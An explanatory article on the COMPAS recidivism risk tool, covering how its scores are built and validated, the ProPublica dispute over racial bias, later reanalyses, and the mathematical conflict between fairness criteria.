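# Bias in algorithms that predict future misbehaviour: the COMPAS case and the prediction of online hate by user

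## How does a model predict future misbehaviour, and how is it checked?

Criminal justice agencies across the United States use statistical tools to estimate how likely a person is to break the law again. Each tool produces a risk score, which ranks people by their estimated chance of a future act such as a rearrest. Jail staff, probation officers, parole boards and some judges use the score to help decide where to house someone, how closely to supervise them or whether to release them.

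The best-known tool of this kind is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It became famous in 2016 through *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation that compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal charges and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

The same technique works on other records of behaviour, such as social media posts and moderators' decisions about them. Researchers have used these to try to predict which users will go on to post hate. In both settings the model learns from records people made of past behaviour, and any bias in those records can pass into its predictions.

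### From past records to a score

A developer first has to choose an outcome, the event that the score will predict. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, first developed COMPAS in 1998 and has revised it since. According to its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company built the general recidivism (reoffending) scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years of the assessment. Separate scales cover violent offences and, for defendants awaiting trial, failure to appear in court or a new felony arrest. Agencies observe arrests, charges and convictions, not offending itself, so in practice one of these has to stand in for the behaviour.

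The developer then needs people whom staff assessed some years ago, so that researchers can look up the outcome in their later records. For the pretrial scale, Northpointe used a large sample of felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan.

With those cases in hand, the developer works out how much each characteristic should count. Florida State University criminologists recount in their *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* that an earlier generation of tools simply added up points, and that professional consensus settled how many points each item was worth. Northpointe estimates the weights from data instead. For violent recidivism, the calculation in its guide has this form:

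violent risk score = − (w₁ × current age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × problems with work and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight that depends on how strongly the item was associated with new violent offences in Northpointe's study data. The two ages are subtracted, so people score lower if they are older or were older when first arrested. Northpointe describes an invented man of 51 with five earlier arrests for assault and similar offences, and the highest possible score for history of violence. Because he was 33 at his first arrest and has always complied with supervision, his risk of violent recidivism is only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8. A young unemployed person who was first arrested early and has a history of failing supervision can score medium or high without any arrests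 for violence.

Northpointe publishes the variables but keeps their weights secret. According to a Stanford Law School (2019) factsheet, the pretrial scale was built using survival analysis, which models how long people go before an event happens, followed by shrinkage. Shrinkage pulls the weights towards zero, because weights that fit one sample closely usually fit the next one less well.

The sum is a raw score that is hard to interpret on its own, so the software converts it into a decile. Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a reference population, or norm group, and divided the ranking into ten roughly equal parts, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). In its mixed norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87, and a score of 0.3 falls in decile 8. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

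A decile ranks a person against a norm group. An 8 means that about 70% of the group scored lower, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. The decile therefore depends on which norm group is used. The 2012 version offered eight, divided by sex and by setting (prison and parole, jail, probation, or a mixture), and each agency picked its own. Northpointe warns that a low decile within a very violent norm group need not indicate a low risk of violence.

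Finally, somebody has to set a threshold, the score at which officials start to treat a person as high risk. The statistics do not determine this score, so an agency with few treatment places might act only on scores of 8 and above, while another might act on scores of 5 and above.

The COMPAS interview has 137 questions on criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes, according to Severson (2026) in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. The number varies by version. *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), on New York City's mental health courts, used 116 items, and California's prison staff ask 74 questions. Only some of the answers go into the prediction. The *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's reply to a 2018 article that said the model had 137 inputs, states that the vast majority of the items measure needs and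 that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". According to the 2012 guide, the general recidivism scale uses 25 items. Both figures can be right if an input can be a scale made up of several questions, as some inputs to the violence formula are, but equivant did not list the six. Race is not an input to any score, according to equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments*.

### What COMPAS is for, and who uses it now

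Northpointe designed COMPAS to inform decisions about placement, supervision and case management. Its questions about needs serve that purpose. For example, a high score for substance abuse can help a probation officer choose a treatment programme. Some states later used COMPAS in sentencing too. According to an opinion from the Michigan Supreme Court (2021), the state's corrections department generally used risk assessment after sentencing, for its own decisions on programmes and placement, before the practice spread to the reports that judges read when they pass sentence.

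The tool is still in wide use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections says on its *COMPAS* page that it relies on the tool from arrest until final discharge. Under its *Initial Classification COMPAS Business Process* (2024), prison staff complete a revised version, COMPAS-R, for many new arrivals before assigning programmes. New York's parole commissioners also receive COMPAS results, but the Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that they often denied release on safety grounds that contradicted those results.

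California's use of COMPAS is less clear. In the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the state's prison department reports that it uses COMPAS to assess needs and draw up rehabilitation plans. Its main predictor of risk is the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, sex and criminal record to estimate the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release. However, *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story published by LAist, reports that the department has used COMPAS to assign recidivism scores for at least a decade. The inventory is consistent with both accounts, because the department also reports that COMPAS helps it to place high-risk parolees with specialised agents, and that staff treat the California Static Risk Assessment as a second opinion on COMPAS.

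### Checking the predictions

To check a risk score, researchers wait until the follow-up period is over and compare the predictions with what happened. They need to use new cases, because a model tested on the people it learned its weights from will look more accurate than it is. This fault is known as overfitting, and equivant complained of it about a rival two-question scale in the 2018 article.

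Suppose that officials scored 100 invented people, flagged those above the threshold as high risk, and looked up their records two years later.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Most of the standard measures come straight out of this table:

- Base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffended: 40 of 100, or 40%.
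- False positive rate, the share flagged among people who did not reoffend: 12 of 60, or 20%.
- False negative rate, the share not flagged among people who did reoffend: 16 of 40, or 40%.
- Positive predictive value, the share who reoffended among people flagged: 24 of 36, or 67%.
- Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right: 24 plus 48 of 100, or 72%.

The 12 people whom officials wrongly flagged appear in two of these measures, as 20% of everyone who stayed out of trouble and 33% of everyone flagged. Both figures are correct, and much of the dispute over COMPAS comes from people using different denominators.

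Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the officials lowered it and flagged 62 people, they might catch 32 of the 40 who reoffend, which cuts the false negative rate to 20%. They might also flag 30 of the 60 who do not, which raises the false positive rate to 50%. Accuracy would fall to 62%, barely better than the 60% they would get by flagging nobody.

Two further measures, calibration and calibration within groups, describe the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated if the observed rate of reoffending matches the predicted rate. If the developers expect half of the people with a score of 7 to reoffend, about half of them should. Calibration within groups requires a given score to correspond to the same observed rate in every group. Academics writing in The Washington Post (2016) reported that among Broward County defendants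 with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score can rank well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every predicted rate is twice what it should be, so researchers need to report calibration as well as the AUC.

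### How well COMPAS predicts

Predictions of reoffending usually have an AUC of about 0.7. Northpointe's guide lists seven studies from Michigan, New York and California, most of them the company's own, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 depending on the place and the outcome. A state study, *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012), found an AUC of 0.71 among people on probation, and rearrest rates of 16.9% for those rated low risk, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. The scale was also well calibrated, since actual rearrest rates stayed close to the expected ones across the ten deciles.

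The newest test is much less favourable to COMPAS, but it measured misconduct inside a jail, so it bears on reoffending only indirectly. At the Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico, staff assess people with COMPAS within 72 hours of admission and use the result to assign them to minimum, medium or maximum security. For a draft report dated January 2026, Severson took 40,170 bookings, covering 18,916 people between April 2021 and December 2024, and checked whether staff recorded any disciplinary infraction before release.

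Infractions rose with the security level. Staff recorded at least one in 9.9% of minimum-security bookings, 16.6% of medium and 26.6% of maximum. However, the AUC was 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Severson calls this "fair", following a published scale, and notes that three broad levels probably understate how well the underlying score predicts. Such labels deserve little weight, because one of the scales Severson cites calls an AUC above 0.64 "good" while another requires more than 0.70.

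When only maximum security counted as high risk, the tool missed 91% of the bookings that led to an infraction and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest. When medium security counted too, it missed 28% but wrongly flagged 57%. The share of flagged bookings that led to an infraction (the positive predictive value) was 26.6% at the stricter threshold and 17.4% at the looser one. Accuracy at the stricter threshold was 83.4%, but a jail that flagged nobody would have been right 85.6% of the time, because only 14.4% of bookings involved an infraction.

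Longer stays explain part of even the rise from 9.9% to 26.6%. People in maximum security stayed 63 days on average, against 22 days in minimum security, so they had more time to break a rule. Per 1,000 people held for 30 days, staff recorded about 235 infractions in minimum security, 240 in medium and 276 in maximum. The gap between minimum and medium nearly disappears. After adjustment for length of stay, the odds of at least one infraction were still 2.35 times as high in maximum as in minimum security. Severson concludes that the jail can keep using COMPAS as one part of its classification system. That seems fair for sorting people into broad bands, but the figures give little support for using it to pick out the individuals who will cause trouble. Severson also compared the AUC across ages and sexes and found little variation, but did not compare racial groups.

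A COMPAS score is based on what happened to earlier people with similar records, so even a more accurate score could not tell an officer whether a particular person will be rearrested. Of every 100 New York probationers whom COMPAS rated high risk, about 54 were rearrested and 46 were not, and the rating could not show which group a person would fall into. Northpointe acknowledges in its guide that risk assessment "is about predicting group behavior" and not about prediction for individuals. It expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances that the software does not register, and encourages them to override it. In Bernalillo County, staff did so in 4.8% of classifications.

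## Was COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

On 23 May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published its story about Broward County, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide who should stay in jail before trial. The story opened with two thefts. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours on her record, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

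Any tool that is wrong about a third of the time will produce pairs like this in both directions, so the claim of bias depends on the outcomes for all the other defendants.

### What ProPublica counted

The reporters describe their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, then matched their names and dates of birth against about 80,000 county criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

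The reporters counted a person as a reoffender if they were arrested again within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The reporters treated scores of 5 and above, which covered both medium and high scores, as higher risk. They cited Northpointe's own guide, according to which supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. They meant to keep only people with two full years of records, which left 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

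| | Black, reoffended | Black, did not | White, reoffended | White, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (5–10) | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Not flagged (1–4) | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 966 | 1,488 |

The standard measures follow directly from these eight counts:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
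| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |
| Accuracy | 2,359 of 3,696 = 63.8% | 1,644 of 2,454 = 67.0% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people who reoffended, it gave low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica argued that the tool made mistakes about both groups at a similar rate, but that its mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones.

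The scale for violent reoffending showed the same pattern. Its false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38% and 63%, respectively. It was also a weak predictor overall, since only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

### Where "45% more likely" came from

Black defendants in the data were more likely to reoffend, and they might also have been younger or had longer records. To account for these differences, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay fixed. The outcome was whether COMPAS rated a person above low risk. The predictors were race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person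 reoffended within two years. The sample was slightly smaller, at 6,172 people, because this analysis also needed details of each person's case.

The coefficient for being Black was 0.477. Coefficients in this kind of model are on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a medium or high score were e^0.477, or 1.61, times as high for a Black defendant as for a white defendant who was the same on every other predictor.

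Getting from 61% higher odds to "45% more likely" takes one more step. The model's constant, −1.526, describes a white man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge who had no prior offences and did not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score, and that of a Black man who was otherwise identical, work out as follows:

white: 1 / (1 + e^1.526) = 17.9%

Black: 1 / (1 + e^(1.526 − 0.477)) = 25.9%

The published figure of 45% comes from comparing 17.9% with 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high. For violent risk, the same calculation with 9.6% and 17.0% gives the published 77%.

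Both numbers are correct for that one type of defendant, but ProPublica presented them as the general gap between Black and white defendants, which the model does not support. If the two men had five prior offences each, the Black man's chance of a medium or high score would be 57.3% and the white man's 45.5%, a relative difference of 26%. In the model, Black defendants are more likely to get a medium or high score in every such comparison, but the size of the gap depends on which defendants are compared.

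Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression must reflect something correlated with race that the regression left out or measured crudely. For instance, COMPAS uses answers about work, education and drug use, which ProPublica did not have.

### Northpointe's defence: predictive parity

Northpointe replied within months with a 37-page report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary by the company (now called equivant), argues that ProPublica chose statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates, and that with the right statistics the scales were equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

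Northpointe argued that the right statistics are the reoffending rates of defendants with a given score. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged reoffended, meaning that they were arrested again. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants reoffended. These figures do not suggest that COMPAS overstated the risk of Black defendants, and if anything they suggest that it slightly understated their risk.

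The argument for this choice is that an official with a new score does not know whether the defendant will reoffend, and so cannot use an error rate that applies only to people who did not reoffend. The company said such rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". It described the racial gap in them as a natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups whose scores are distributed differently.

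ProPublica stood by its findings and asked readers to consider the scores from the defendant's perspective. COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that a system could be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence and still be biased from the point of view of the defendant. ProPublica's reply wrongly described the 45% and 23% as shares of the higher-risk defendants, when they are shares of the people who did not reoffend. The error rates among higher-risk defendants are the 37% and 41% that Northpointe relied on.

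A separate document, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, goes through the company's objections one at a time. Three of its answers matter most.

ProPublica replied to the base-rate criticism that its regression had already adjusted for reoffending. This answers the criticism only in part, because the regression adjusts for whether each person was rearrested, not for how likely rearrest was when staff calculated the score. Someone with a 60% chance of rearrest may not be rearrested, but a good risk score would still have been high. If Black defendants who were not rearrested had started out at high measured risk more often than white defendants who were not rearrested, a racial gap would remain after this adjustment even with a perfectly fair score.

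ProPublica also compared likelihood ratios, meaning the share of reoffenders whom the tool flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders whom it flagged. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, however, 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should raise the odds of reoffending, and the resulting odds also depend on the starting odds. A flag was more informative about white defendants, but their starting odds were lower. Before scoring, the odds of reoffending were 1,901 to 1,795 for a Black defendant, or about 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, which is a 63% chance. For a white defendant the odds started at 0.65,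 and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, or 59%.

ProPublica's third answer was much stronger. Northpointe had complained that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, the false positive rates fell, as Northpointe had predicted, to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. But the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

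The one mistake ProPublica conceded was that its analysis of violent reoffending included overlapping time periods for four of 10,985 people. It said that removing them would change nothing.

### A test borrowed from education and psychology

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though they said they were not advocating for COMPAS or supporting the use of risk scores at sentencing. They accused ProPublica of ignoring existing standards for deciding whether a test is biased, which psychologists and educational testers wrote for things like entrance exams. Under these standards, a difference in average scores between two groups is not bias. A test is biased if it predicts better for one group than the other, or if the same score goes with different outcomes in the two groups.

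Flores and colleagues took ProPublica's data, kept the 5,278 Black and white defendants, and applied both checks. For the quality of prediction they compared AUCs and found 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants, a difference well within chance. For the meaning of a score they built up a regression in steps, this time predicting rearrest:

- With age, sex and race only, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of rearrest.
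- With the COMPAS decile added, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds by 1.30, and the figure for race fell to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. This is the test of the intercept, which asks whether one group has a higher rearrest rate at every score.
- With a term that let the effect of the decile differ by race, that term came out at 0.99, where 1 means no difference. This is the test of the slope, which asks whether rearrest rises with the score equally fast in both groups.

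COMPAS passed both tests. The raw rearrest rates were 29% for white and 35% for Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% for those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% for those with high scores.

The tests are sound, and ProPublica had not run them, but they support COMPAS on only one comparison, between Black and white defendants on the general scale. In the same regressions, women had 0.61 times the odds of rearrest of men with the same score, age and race, a statistically significant difference. ProPublica had also found that 47.5% of high-scoring women reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of high-scoring men. By the standard that clears COMPAS on race, the score overstated women's risk in Broward County. Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, which the county did not use. The violent scale also looks less even between races than the general one, since 38% of high-scoring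 white defendants and 47% of high-scoring Black defendants had a new arrest for violence.

Flores and colleagues raised several objections to ProPublica's tests, including one about a survival model that compared high scorers with low scorers. High-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring ones, but for Black defendants the ratio was only 2.99, and ProPublica concluded that the score worked differently for the two groups. The p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was about 0.058. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and Flores and colleagues argued that a sample of over 10,000 calls for a much stricter one. They were right that ProPublica had relied too heavily on this result. Even if the difference were real, it would hardly show that COMPAS was harsh on Black defendants. The ratio is smaller for them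 largely because low-scoring Black defendants reoffended more often than low-scoring white ones.

They also objected, as Northpointe had, to the merging of medium and high scores, and recalculated the errors with the threshold in both places.

| | Black, 5 and above | White, 5 and above | Black, 8 and above | White, 8 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
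| False negative rate | 28% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 59% | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues concluded from this that the results change when one follows recommended practice. The overall level of error does change a great deal, but the racial gap that ProPublica reported appears at both thresholds, so this part of the rejoinder confirms it. The table does weaken ProPublica's complaint that COMPAS flagged more Black defendants than reoffended, because that depends on the threshold. With the threshold at 8, COMPAS flagged 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants, far fewer than reoffended in either group.

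Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the tool on the wrong people. Northpointe had developed the general and violent scales for people on probation or parole, and it had a different scale for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica had excluded the probationers and parolees and kept the defendants. This is a fair point about the scales' intended use, but the county did give them to defendants before trial, and ProPublica replied that this was the main use of the scores there. Flores and colleagues set aside whether the county should have done so. Their own finding that COMPAS was unbiased comes from the same pretrial defendants, so the objection applies to their analysis too.

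### The error that both sides missed

For three years researchers used ProPublica's files to test new ideas about fairness, and the files became perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) then plotted the dates on which staff had scored people and pointed out that the criminal records stopped at the start of April 2016. People scored after 1 April 2014 could not have had two full years of follow-up, so they should not have been in the two-year file. The file nevertheless included 998 such people, all of whom had reoffended.

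ProPublica's file included people whose records covered two years, as well as anyone who had reoffended within two years. A person scored in October 2014 and arrested the following spring was included, but a person scored that same month who did not reoffend in the eighteen months on record was left out, because two years had not yet passed. As a result, the file had 44% more two-year reoffenders than it should have had.

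When Barenstein dropped everyone scored after 1 April 2014, the two-year reoffending rate for the whole sample fell from 45.1% to 36.2%, and other figures also changed.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
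| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

ProPublica's main finding holds even though its data mistakenly included too many reoffenders. The false positive rate could not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake did not affect them. The false negative rate hardly changed, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra reoffenders and 63% of the others.

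The correction weakens Northpointe's preferred figures more. Barely half of the people COMPAS flagged were arrested again within two years, and among white defendants the share was slightly under half. The gap in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants widened from about four points to six, and the gap in accuracy from three points to more than six. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the problem when they reanalysed the data, so their published reoffending rates are also too high.

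The correction also undoes part of ProPublica's reply to the company. Barenstein's rates imply that COMPAS flagged about 32% of white defendants and that 30% of white defendants reoffended, so the tool no longer appears to have underestimated their risk. Among Black defendants, about 57% were flagged and 43% reoffended, a larger gap than before the correction.

### Did ProPublica misjudge the role of age?

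The most serious challenge to the "45% more likely" claim came from Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), computer scientists who thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, they tried to work out part of the secret formula from its scores.

Their method relied on people with clean records. In the published formula, only the two ages can lower a score, and everything else raises it. A person arrested for the first time, with no history of violence, drug use or trouble at work, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. On a plot of everyone's raw score against age, the bottom edge should show the effect of age alone. According to Northpointe's guide, that edge should be a straight line, but in the Broward data it was a curve. On the general scale, the score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033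 a year from 33 to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

This matters for ProPublica's regression, which put everyone into three age bands and treated a man of 26 like a man of 44. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so any age effect the bands missed could show up in the coefficient for race. The two people in the thefts with which ProPublica began were 18 and 41. On this curve, that age difference alone is worth about 1.1 points of raw score, nearly a quarter of the whole range in Northpointe's mixed norm group.

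Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the prediction error for the general score by only 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, so unequal error rates can arise without a hidden dependence on race.

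Rudin and colleagues are too confident about how much this overturns. When they repeated ProPublica's regression on their own version of the data, they also got a large coefficient for race. Their data lacked all 12 items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, and much of the score remained unexplained after they had removed the effect of age. A small improvement in prediction error is compatible with a modest racial gap that still pushes some people over a threshold. They acknowledged that nobody outside the company could verify their reconstruction. They showed that ProPublica's 45% depends on an assumption about age that is probably wrong, but not that the true figure is zero. None of their work bears on the false positive rates, which are calculated without regression.

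Their larger complaint was that the formula was secret. If Northpointe had published it, nobody would have had to guess how it treated age. They also found people with long criminal records and very low scores. One had 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery, but a violence score of 1. That might be the result of a typing error, a missing record or the formula itself. They pointed out that with more than 100 questions on the form, even a 1% error rate per answer would put a mistake on most people's questionnaires, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of catching it.

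Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal. They said that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and written for practitioners, and that the transformations applied to variables were beyond its scope. They added that every agency using COMPAS had full access to the variables, logic and scoring process, and that the critics had counted charges where COMPAS counts arrests. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quoted and answered their reply.

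Rudin and colleagues came close to conceding the point about age, replying that the guide prints an equation and that a reporter or probation officer could understandably read it as one. On access, they noted that the person being scored is not part of the agency. The objection about arrests had more force. When they redid the plots with arrests instead of charges, the link between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer, so their earlier finding that COMPAS hardly used criminal history was probably overstated. They also welcomed signs that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

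### What is still in dispute

The counts are no longer disputed. Among Broward County defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS flagged Black people about twice as often as white people, according to the tables of both ProPublica and its critics. ProPublica's tables also showed from the beginning that Black and white defendants with the same score were arrested again at similar rates.

People who accept both facts can still disagree about the word "bias". For Flores and colleagues, a test is biased if a score of 7 predicts a different likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. For ProPublica, bias depends on who is harmed by the test's mistakes, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated higher risk. Better data on Broward County cannot settle which definition to use. A tool can rarely satisfy both, because the two measures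 conflict mathematically when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that different rearrest rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". If police are quicker to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often Black defendants offend. Neither ProPublica's tables nor the slope and intercept tests can detect this. Detecting it requires a different kind of analysis, such as the causal one that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai published in 2026.

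The dispute over whether COMPAS gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants of the same age with the same record is about facts rather than definitions. ProPublica's regression suggests that it does, while Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction suggests that it barely does. Both analyses lacked the weights and many of the answers used to calculate the scores, all of which Northpointe has always had.

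## Why can the fairness criteria not all be met at once?

Suppose a tool scores 100 Green people and 100 Purple people. It flags 20 in each group, and 15 of each 20 reoffend, so the positive predictive value is 75% in both. In total, however, 40 Green people reoffend but only 20 Purple people do. The tool wrongly flags five people in each group, but its false positive rate is 8.3% for Green people (5 of the 60 who do not reoffend) and 6.25% for Purple people (5 of the 80 who do not reoffend).

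*The COMPAS case* (Rodà, 2025) uses this example to teach students that unequal false positive rates do not prove discrimination, and suggests that the gap in Broward County arose in the same way. The different denominators of the false positive rates explain only part of that gap, because COMPAS also wrongly flagged a larger share of all Black defendants (805 of 3,696, or 22%) than of all white defendants (349 of 2,454, or 14%). Calculating how much of the gap comes from the base rates requires a formula that connects all the measures.

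### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova published that formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), soon after the dispute over COMPAS began. It follows from the table of outcomes for a single group, where N is the number of people in the group and p is its base rate. TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and TN and FN are the numbers of true and false negatives.

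| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | TP | FN | p × N |
| Did not reoffend | FP | TN | (1 − p) × N |

With FPR for the false positive rate, FNR for the false negative rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, the derivation has four steps:

1. The tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders and flags the rest, so TP = p × N × (1 − FNR).
2. Of the people flagged, a share PPV reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
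3. Putting the first line into the second gives FP = p × N × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The false positive rate is FP divided by (1 − p) × N. The N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

These steps use only the definitions, so the identity holds for any method of sorting people into flagged and not flagged, including a judge's intuition. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds that a member of the group reoffends, without taking the score into account. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the other two factors are equal, so the false positive rates are proportional to those odds. The false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, in which case both rates are zero.

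### What the identity implies for Broward County

ProPublica's counts fit the identity exactly, as they must.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product, the false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, their false positive rates would still have differed. With the Black group's figures (63% and 28%), white defendants would have had a false positive rate of 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 27%, against 45% for Black defendants. With the white group's figures, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate of 38%, against 23% for white defendants. Depending on which group's figures are used, the difference in base rates alone accounts for 15 to 17 of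 the 21 points between the groups' actual false positive rates.

Barenstein's corrected base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. If the white group had had the Black group's corrected figures for the other two measures, its false positive rate would have been about 25%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The correction therefore makes the effect of the base rates slightly larger.

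Chouldechova set out three ways to adjust a tool, each of which gives up a different kind of equality. Applied to Broward County, they look like this:

- A developer could keep the positive predictive values equal and also equalise the false positive rates. COMPAS would then have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders, when it actually missed 28%.
- Keeping the positive predictive values equal and equalising the false negative rates would leave a gap in the false positive rates, as in the substitution above.
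- Equalising both error rates would make a flag mean different things. If both groups had had the white group's error rates, 70% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants.

### The same conflict in the scores

The identity applies once somebody has set a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the score itself. They treated a score as an estimated probability between 0 and 1 and asked it to meet three conditions:

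- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: the people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: the people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates, but they apply to a score before a threshold is set. ProPublica in effect complained that COMPAS violated these conditions, and the company's defenders replied that it met the calibration condition.

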